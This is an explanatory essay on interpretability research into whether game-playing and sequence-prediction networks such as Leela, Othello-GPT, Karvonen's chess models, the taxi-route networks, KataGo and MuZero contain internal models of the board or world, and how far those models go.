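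The cause of the mistake seems to be White's own pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3 but plays no part in the mate. Without that pawn, the mating move had a probability of 91.7 per cent. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. According to Lin and colleagues, the network gives too much weight to such defensive connections, so it is less likely to move the queen while she counts as protected. The network therefore contained the information that makes the move checkmate, but a rule of thumb about protecting pieces outweighed it.

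They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves in many positions. On average, only 7 per cent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. The network therefore seems to assess rival moves largely in parallel and to choose between them late. This does not show how it assesses each move, since rules of thumb for different moves could also use separate features. Their detailed account covers one position in one network, and they could not interpret some of the features.

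### Whether the look-ahead was necessary

These experiments weaken the objection to premise 2 based on networks that play well without search, because at least one such network looks ahead. They don't establish the premise, because Leela also uses rules of thumb, which can override a line it has correctly worked out.

The experiments show only parts of the transition model that this look-ahead requires. One part is in the rook heads, which carry information about what a rook would attack from a square it has not reached. Nobody has shown that Leela represents the complete position after a move. Jenner writes in his forum post that his group first thought of probing for future positions, which would have required guessing whether Leela represents the most likely future position or a separate one for each possible move, and in what format.

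Finding look-ahead in one network also does not show that the network needed it to play well. Leela's training examples came from searches, and its design gives each square a place to store information about moves. Another network might have learned to play equally well without look-ahead. Even in Leela, look-ahead might be decisive in a few positions and redundant in most. Jenner told AXRP that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. He guesses that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but the network can often find the right move by rules of thumb anyway.

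Reductions in log odds on chosen puzzles cannot settle this, because they do not say how many games Leela would lose without look-ahead. A direct test would disable the connections that carry information back from later moves, in every position of complete games, and have the weakened network play the original. If the weakened version scored a share s of the points, the Elo formula gives a loss of

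400 × log₁₀((1 − s) / s)

rating points. A share of 0.36 would mean a loss of about 100 points, and 0.24 a loss of about 200. The researchers would also have to disable equally large but unrelated connections in another copy, to see how much of the loss came from damage of any kind.

The ratings that Sandmann and colleagues give for each layer do not measure the importance of look-ahead, because cutting off the last layers removes everything those layers do, including their rules of thumb. Disabling the rook heads would be a cleaner test, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Those heads probably also help Leela to judge the present position, so disabling them would exaggerate the importance of look-ahead. Other parts of the network may take over some of their work, which would make look-ahead seem less important than it is. In BT4, for example, cutting the links that three features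 use to carry the bishop's control to h7 lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent.

Even a large loss would show only that this network depends on look-ahead. To test whether other networks could do without it, researchers would have to train new ones of the same size on the same games while preventing them from passing information back from later moves. If one of these matched Leela's rating, look-ahead would be unnecessary at that level. If all of them fell well short, that would be good evidence that networks trained this way need look-ahead to play so well, although another kind of program might still do without it.

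## Board positions found inside networks that see only lists of moves

Leela receives the board as input, but some other networks receive only lists of moves, such as "e4 e5 Nf3", and learn to predict the next one. The lists don't describe the board, how the pieces move or what a capture does. If a probe can read the position from such a network's activations, the network must have computed the position from the moves.

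### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, in which two players place discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over, which changes their colour.

A list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but not what colour each disc is, because a disc can change colour many times. A player has to know the colours to tell whether a move is legal, and they cannot be calculated as a weighted sum of the moves.

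In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It starts with no information about which squares are neighbours. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people in championships.

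In games it had not seen, the copy of the network trained on random games ranked an illegal move first 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.17 per cent for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Random games contain no strategy, so the first copy's low error rate shows only that it has learned which moves are legal.

Memorising games cannot explain the network's low error rate. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the network on 20 million games that never began with one of them, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. On games that did begin with that move, the copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

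To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only form weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27 to 29 per cent for linear probes on an untrained network. The error rate of probes with an extra layer of their own fell to 1.7 per cent on the copy trained on random games and 9.4 per cent on the copy trained on championship games, but stayed above 25 per cent on an untrained network.

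The researchers next changed the board that the probe read and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. They picked one disc, for example a white disc on e6, and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from a board with a black disc on e6, and α sets the size of the step. The list of moves stayed the same. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers in a row, because later layers drew on unaltered information from earlier moves and partly restored the original board.

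The researchers compared the network's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. A single wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. The adjustment reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about one wrong choice in every 17 cases.

The researchers also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. This is the most convincing result in the paper because the network could not have learned from its training games which moves usually follow those positions. It must have used the altered representation to work out which moves were legal.

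Kenneth Li has compared the Othello-GPT experiment to a crow sitting outside the window while two friends play Othello inside and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves too, and a grid of two kinds of seeds on its perch matches the board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that the crow uses the seeds. Beckmann and Queloz retell this story in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) to defend the view that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board.

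### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes left room for doubt. A probe with its own hidden layer can do some calculation, so it might have computed part of the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Their linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of using the labels black, white and empty. On the same network, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

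A little arithmetic shows why the wording matters so much. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then

c = s × p,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain s, a weighted sum can read it off, but no weighted sum of s and p gives their product. A linear probe for colour can therefore find the empty squares and do little more than guess about the rest. The more powerful probes could learn to calculate the product.

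Storing the board this way suits the network's task because a single rule for legal moves, stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs", works for both Black and White.

Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to edit the board. They turned an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the 0.12 from the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02.

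Beckmann and Queloz discuss why it matters whether a linear probe can find the board in Othello-GPT. If only a complicated probe could find it, a sceptic could object that the network doesn't represent the board. A clever enough classifier could find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say that the model represents them. A successful linear probe answers much of this objection because each layer of the network begins by forming weighted sums of its input. If a weighted sum is enough to read the board, the next layer can read it too.

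Beckmann and Queloz also report that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so a flat plot of them looks roughly like the board. They did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter, more jumbled grid when they trained probes on an untrained network. The edits to the board are stronger evidence that the representation matters, because they change what the network does.

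### What happens between moves

Othello-GPT represents the current state of the board, and its choices depend on that representation. It is less clear whether the network also has a transition model, which would represent how each move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can identify which discs the latest move has turned over. When they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions largely shifted to match the board on which that disc had not turned. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors with the edit and 1.69 without it.

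The discs that have just turned over are the difference between the previous board and the present one, so the network represents the effect of the last move, which is part of what a transition model provides. But nobody showed that the network computes the effects of a possible move before it is played, and it doesn't need to, because the present board is enough to determine whether a move is legal.

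The network also cannot track the game as a person would, by updating the board after every move. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed about earlier moves, so each update would have to happen in a higher layer than the one before. The network has eight layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

Late in the game, from about move 30, Nanda and colleagues increasingly often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. With few empty squares left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz interpret this as the network using shortcuts when it can. But editing the network's internal board in 1,000 late positions changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network still uses the board at this stage.

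### A board assembled from local rules

In 2024, a group of researchers investigated whether Othello-GPT calculates the board with a compact procedure or with a large collection of unrelated rules, a "bag of heuristics". Their best guess was that it had learned a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact procedure.

In one of these rules, a single neuron pushes the representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs" when a player has just moved to a4 and the squares b4 and c4 are occupied. This is usually right, because the new disc has probably trapped the discs on b4 and c4 against one on d4. The rule applies only to those squares, so the network needs other neurons to do the same elsewhere on the board. The neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers then correct the result.

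The researchers found something similar where the network computes which moves are legal. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, about 17 for each square where a player can move. They found 610 neurons that respond almost perfectly to a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. When they switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of that move fell by an average of about 1.5 per cent, so each neuron contributes only a little. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone. These could help the network because corner moves, for example, are impossible at the start and more likely to be legal later.

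This finding is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that such networks succeed by heuristics and have no model. The network's design forces it to do most of its work in parallel, in a small number of steps, and many partial rules that correct one another may be close to the best it can do. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone who could see only what the processor was doing. And a complete list of the patterns that make a move legal is the rule of Othello written out case by case, not an approximation to it.

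More importantly, a network can assemble a state representation from local rules. The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed requires a simple function that reads the state from the activations, but it does not restrict how earlier layers produced them. Different rules can compute different parts of the representation, provided that the parts fit together and the network uses the result.

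The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has a general model of how moves change the board. Someone who knows Othello has one rule for turning discs over and can apply it to any line on a board of any size. Othello-GPT's rule for a4 does not even apply to the next row. The evidence therefore supports an accurate representation of the board much better than it supports a general model of moves. It also undermines the argument's assumption that a program must have either rules of thumb or a model, because in Othello-GPT a very large number of small rules produce the representation of the board.

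### A chess network trained on written games

Nanda and colleagues had little success with the Othello network trained on human games, which raised the possibility that a network needs millions of random games to learn a clear representation of the board. Karvonen (2024) tested this with chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained two networks, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games people had played on Lichess. The networks read each game in standard notation, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character.

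The smaller network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo, they scored 46 and 64 per cent of the points. Under the Elo formula, those scores imply ratings of roughly 1270 and 1400. In a random sample of 100 games, every one had stopped matching any game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not repeating games they had memorised.

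Linear probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.1 per cent of the time in the smaller network and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks. Each probe chose among 13 possibilities, because a square may be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in describing the pieces as "mine" and "yours". An accuracy of 99.6 per cent still means about one wrong square in every four positions. It also leaves open whether the network treats a position the same way when different orders of moves lead to it.

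To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found a piece that a network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations. The list of moves still implied that the pawn was there. He then drew five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. For the larger network, 92.0 per cent were legal, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit.

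Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, and at least 6.6 per cent were legal only if that pawn was gone, for example because another piece moved to the empty square. Mere reluctance to move the pawn would not produce such moves, since the network's other moves would still have been legal on the original board. The edit was less precise than in Othello, however, and made the network's representation of some other pawns less distinct.

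In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) applied a different tool to chess and Othello networks: the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers do not tell it which features to look for, but they still have to interpret the ones it finds. Many of the features reflected only superficial properties of the text. But one responded to a knight on f3, another to a rook threatening a queen, and a third to moves that answer a check by creating a pin on a diagonal. The features for threats and pins responded wherever on the board these occurred, unlike the Othello neuron that works only for a4.

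### The skill of the players

Karvonen's networks also represent the players' skill, which is not visible on the board but helps predict the next move in a game between people. Linear probes of the larger network's activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network.

Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added the difference to the network's activations while it played, or subtracted it. These are the larger network's shares of the points in 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish:

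| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network's training likely explains the second row. The network learned to predict players' next moves, and people who open with 20 random moves are probably weak players. A probe classified 99.4 per cent of these games as the work of weak players. The network therefore seems to have predicted weak moves although it could produce better ones, and adding skill recovered much of its strength.

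In the random positions, the same network with the same weights scored 16.7 per cent when imitating weak players and 43.2 per cent when imitating strong ones. A poor score therefore doesn't show that a network represents the board poorly, because the network may be imitating weak players.

### Larger language models

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks are tiny compared with commercial chatbots. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

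Training the models on ordinary text first did not generally help. After learning from 2,000 random games, GPT-2 was wrong 74.4 per cent of the time if it had first been trained on text and 49.2 per cent if it had not. The amount of Othello data made far more difference. When Mistral was trained on Othello alone, its error rate fell from 48.2 per cent with 2,000 games to 8.3 per cent with two million, and below 0.1 per cent with the full set.

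When the models had to produce two moves at a time, errors rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent even with the full set. Yuan and Søgaard link this to the difficulty of long-term planning. That seems doubtful, because the moves in these games are random and follow no plan. The models may instead find it harder to represent a board that their own move has just changed, which would mean they are weak at modelling transitions between positions.

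Yuan and Søgaard also tried to show that different models learn the same board. They looked for a linear transformation that turns one model's activations into another's, and reported similarities between 69.2 and 97.2 per cent. They regard this as much stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in two respects. Two models could have similar activations because both record which moves the players have made, without either representing the colours of the discs. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with that little training chose illegal moves about a quarter to a third of the time or more, so they can hardly have shared an accurate board.

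Ordinary large models can learn to follow the rules of a board game almost perfectly from lists of moves. A particular chatbot may not have learned to do this for chess, since its training covers many other subjects, from recipes to legal documents, and may have done little to reward keeping track of a chess board.

### What illegal moves show

In 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the programmer Yossi Kreinin each argued that chatbots' illegal moves show they have no model of the chess board. Marcus emphasises that a chatbot can recite the rules of chess correctly and then break them. Kreinin argues that a system that has read so much about chess should at least have learned that a player needs to know where the pieces are.

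A chatbot that makes illegal chess moves is missing something. A conventional engine with a correct board and a correct move generator never makes an illegal move, however badly it plays. If a chatbot tries to move a bishop through a pawn, it has the position or the rule wrong, or it isn't applying one of them. Good play in the opening doesn't refute this, because a chatbot can repeat openings from memory.

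But an illegal move does not show which of these went wrong, and it does not show that the chatbot lacks a board altogether. Karvonen's larger network represents the board and uses it, yet 0.2 per cent of its moves are illegal. If the mistakes are independent of one another, it will make at least one in

1 − 0.998^40 ≈ 8 per cent

of games in which it has to make 40 moves. For the smaller network, the figure is about 15 per cent. Anyone who played a dozen games against either of them would probably see an illegal move, and could wrongly conclude that there was no board inside.

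A network that is given the exact board position at every move can still choose illegal moves almost all the time. DeepMind's move-scoring network did so when it could pick any move in its notation, because it had never learned to give illegal moves low scores.

Marcus and Kreinin could fairly reply that nobody has shown a reliable board inside a general chatbot, and that small networks trained only on games are a poor guide. The small networks refute the claim that learning to predict text never produces a board representation, but they leave open whether it has done so in a system trained mostly on other things. Researchers with access to a chatbot's activations could find out with the same probes and edits. Someone who can see only its moves could learn more from the pattern of its mistakes than from a single one. If illegal moves become more frequent as the game gets longer, but disappear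 when the chatbot receives the current position instead of the list of moves, it can probably apply the rules but loses track of the pieces. If they persist even when it receives the position, it is more likely to have trouble with the rules.

A chatbot that writes out the position before each move is easier to judge, because its text contains a representation of the board that anyone can check, whether or not its activations contain another. Such a chatbot might make far fewer illegal moves than one that answers immediately, even if both used the same network.

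### Whether legality and strength rise together

In any test where an illegal move loses the game, a program's measured playing strength depends partly on how often its moves are legal. A program that makes legal moves with probability q, and needs n moves to finish a game, completes a share q^n of its games. With 40 moves, that is 13 per cent if q is 0.95, 67 per cent if q is 0.99 and 96 per cent if q is 0.999. A program with a low rate of legal moves cannot score well in such a test, however good its legal moves are. Raising that rate improves its rating even if it gets no better at choosing among legal moves.

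Networks that almost always make legal moves can still differ widely in strength. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games makes almost no illegal moves but has learned no strategy. Karvonen's two networks differ by only 0.2 percentage points in their share of legal moves, but by about 130 Elo points in strength. When he subtracted skill from the larger network in normal games, its score fell from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent, equivalent to a loss of nearly 500 Elo points, while more than 98 per cent of its moves remained legal. The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested at Horde came last, although 96 per cent of its moves were legal.

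When illegal moves are penalised, a network's rating depends on both how often its moves are legal and how well it chooses among legal moves. A tester can separate these abilities by reporting the rate of legal moves, then measuring strength while another program removes illegal moves before the network chooses. If a chatbot's rating rises sharply with this help, its judgement was better than its unaided results suggested. The rise would not show whether the chatbot judged moves using an internal representation of the board or patterns in the text.

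## Strong performance with a model that is incomplete or inconsistent

A program can make legal moves almost all the time without representing its domain at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores all previous moves and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

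Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess networks represent the board, but a network's model may still be worse than its results suggest. It may be incomplete, leaving out part of the state or the rules. It may also be inconsistent, treating the same state differently depending on how it arose, so that no single description of the domain fits everything the network does.

### Two tests of consistency

Vafa and colleagues consider domains with finitely many states, in which each legal action leads to exactly one next state. The current state determines which sequences of actions can legally follow, so two histories should allow the same continuations if and only if they lead to the same state.

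The compression test checks whether a network treats different routes to the same state alike. In tic-tac-toe, with the squares numbered from 1 to 9, the moves 1, 5, 9 and the moves 9, 5, 1 produce the same position, with X in two opposite corners and O in the centre. A network fails the test if it accepts the continuation 2, 3, 8 after one of these openings but rejects it after the other.

The distinction test checks whether a network can tell different states apart. After the moves 1, 5, 9 and after 1, 9, 5, the same three squares are full and the same six moves are legal, but O holds the centre in the first game and X holds it in the second. If play continues 2, 3, 8, O completes the middle column in the first game and the game ends. In the second, neither player has a line and X can still play 4, so the continuation 2, 3, 8, 4 is legal only there. No shorter continuation is legal in one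 game but not the other. A network that tracked only which squares were full would list the right next moves in both positions and still fail this test.

Because a network gives every continuation some probability, the researchers count a continuation as accepted only if each of its steps gets more than 1 per cent. For each pair of histories in the compression test, they draw 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history. The network fails the pair if it rejects any of them after the other. For the distinction test, they report recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

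### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues turned each ride into a list of its start, its destination and a series of compass directions, such as "east" or "north-west". They trained GPT-type networks to predict the next direction, without giving them the map. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, as if to allow for traffic, and a third from random walks through the city.

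On ordinary measures, all three networks did very well. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and between 96 and 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting point and destination. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the networks' activations in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

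The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
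| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues used 6,400 routes from each network to draw the street map that its outputs implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary street only when a route made no sense without one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would need flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because the procedure drew a map much closer to the real one when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors.

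The procedure used to make the drawing determines where each imaginary street goes, so the drawing is not a copy of something stored in the network. But it does show that no plausible street map fits the routes.

The detour results are harder to interpret, because training only on shortest routes gives a network no examples of recovering after leaving one. It may therefore fail after a detour however well it represents the streets. The network trained on random walks also complicates the link between consistency and robustness. It failed the compression test for half the states and produced an impossible map, yet 97 per cent of its routes were valid even when the researchers replaced half its turns.

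The compression test is very strict, because a single disagreement among 30 long continuations counts as complete failure. It was also strict when applied to GPT-4, a model from 2023, in puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 21 per cent for compression. To measure compression, Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, then checked whether it reached the same verdicts under both on up to five further statements. If GPT-4 had made unrelated mistakes in about 16 per cent of its judgements, its verdicts would have matched on all five statements about 21 per cent of the time. The low score therefore shows that GPT-4 was unreliable at this task, but not that it had a systematically different picture of the seats.

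### Why random games teach more about the board

On the same tests, the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98 per cent for compression and 100 per cent for distinction recall, while the copy trained on championship games scored 0 and 27 per cent. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the first copy completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, and the second completed 5 per cent.

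One would expect this from the training data. In a random game, every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction is the exact list of legal moves, which depends only on the board. A mistake about the colour of a disc can make that prediction worse. Champions play only a few of the legal moves, and they repeat familiar openings. A network can predict many of their moves from what usually comes next, and its predictions get only slightly worse if it misjudges the legality of a move that no champion would make.

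The copy trained on random games also had far more games to learn from but, judging by the taxi routes, quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The network trained on routes with traffic had more than ten times as many examples as the one trained on the shortest routes, and was about 17 times as large, but scored no better overall.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the championship copy, because Vafa and colleagues took the openings for the compression test from random games, which are unlike anything it had learned from. A network that predicts people's moves can also predict better by treating two routes to the same position differently, since the earlier moves are evidence about who is playing. Karvonen's chess network, for instance, predicted weak moves after a random opening. Failing the compression test is therefore partly a sign that the network models the players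 as well as the board. The illegal moves after small detours are better evidence of a poor model of the board, because an illegal move is a bad prediction whoever is playing.

A network may also represent only as much of the board as its task requires. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The networks' boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. Such an incomplete model is adequate for naming a legal move but a handicap for working out which player has more discs.

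### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Physics offers a famous case of excellent prediction from an incomplete account. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover, such as the path of a falling stone.

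Vafa, Chang and their colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. The network learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had also learned something like Newton's law, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should learn this from few examples, because the force is a simple function of them.

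After the network had seen the true forces for 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, its predictions for the rest were visibly wrong. The researchers then trained it on forces in about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

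Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules of thumb. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest a more specific explanation. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. A weighted sum of the values in the network's representation of those symbols could only roughly recover the coordinates, and a network that represents position in a distorted way can hardly calculate distances.

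When Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, what the networks represented depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given up to 100 earlier positions represented the shape of the ellipse. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but recovered the force less well, at about 0.9. For a network given only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks given the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

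So in this experiment, the better predictor was the one with less of Newton's law in it. The finding about the other network is less impressive than it looks. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's position x obeys

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The two earlier positions are the network's input and the next position is its output, so a weighted sum of input and output already gives the force approximately. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a model that is nearly part of the requested output hardly counts as emergent. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations to see whether the predictions changed.

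The ellipse counts as a state representation because it determines where the planet will go next. But it applies only to a planet moving undisturbed around one sun. If another star passed by, the ellipse would change, and a network that only fitted ellipses could not calculate the change. Liu and colleagues expect a network that represents forces to perform better in unfamiliar cases like this, though they did not test it.

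### The circular groups in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a tree search that uses the exact rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beat KataGo almost every time.

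Their attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could also use in its own search. Its first successful trick made KataGo pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules, but this worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After the researchers blocked that trick, the attacker learned a better one, which was to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, then surround and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

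The attacker won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, much more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

The attacker scores 97.3 per cent against KataGo but is otherwise a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs. Under the Elo formula, that score would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which beats professionals, who easily beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because a player with a higher rating should do better against every opponent.

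People can use the strategy without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players, mostly skilled ones, have since beaten several other leading programs the same way. A beginner might have trouble setting up the ring, but human players of any level can learn to defend against it.

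KataGo's developers began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a retrained one succeeded again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. One was nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns training against each other. The other was a Go program built around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods.

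| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

For each defence, the researchers trained the attacker further against the new program, and the winning method was again a ring. The variations, such as a longer ring or fewer stones inside it, make little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which the December 2023 version gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. The defences increased the computation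 needed for attacks, and some of the new attackers failed against deeper search. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't establish how well later versions would hold up.

KataGo's defeats come from misjudging whether a ring of stones can survive. That judgement is a learned rule of thumb about the present position. The transition model is not at fault, since the search applies the rules exactly and the network receives the true board. KataGo's developer suggested that the network decides whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring points, a method that fails for large loops. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design is the only cause. Search does not correct the misjudgement, because the capture is usually too far ahead, and by the time the search reaches it the ring is lost. Similarly, when Leela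 overrode correct solutions in chess, its network had worked out the winning line but had a misplaced preference for safety.

### MuZero's learned model

KataGo has exact transitions and sometimes poor judgement. MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, has to learn its transitions too. It consists of three learned functions:

- s = h(o) turns the observations o into a list of numbers s, called the hidden state.
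- (r, s′) = g(s, a) takes a hidden state and an action a, and gives a predicted reward r and the next hidden state s′.
- (p, v) = f(s) gives the probabilities p of the moves to consider and the value v, an estimate of how well the game will go.

MuZero looks ahead by repeatedly applying a learned transition model, g, and uses the rules of the game only for the current position. It matched AlphaZero's strong play at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

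But MuZero's hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. DeepMind trained MuZero by comparing only its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with what happened in games and with the results of its searches. In a tic-tac-toe position where every line already contains both an X and an O, the game must end in a draw, so the hidden state could leave out who holds which square. Leaving out such details helps in domains like video games, where most of the picture has no effect on the score.

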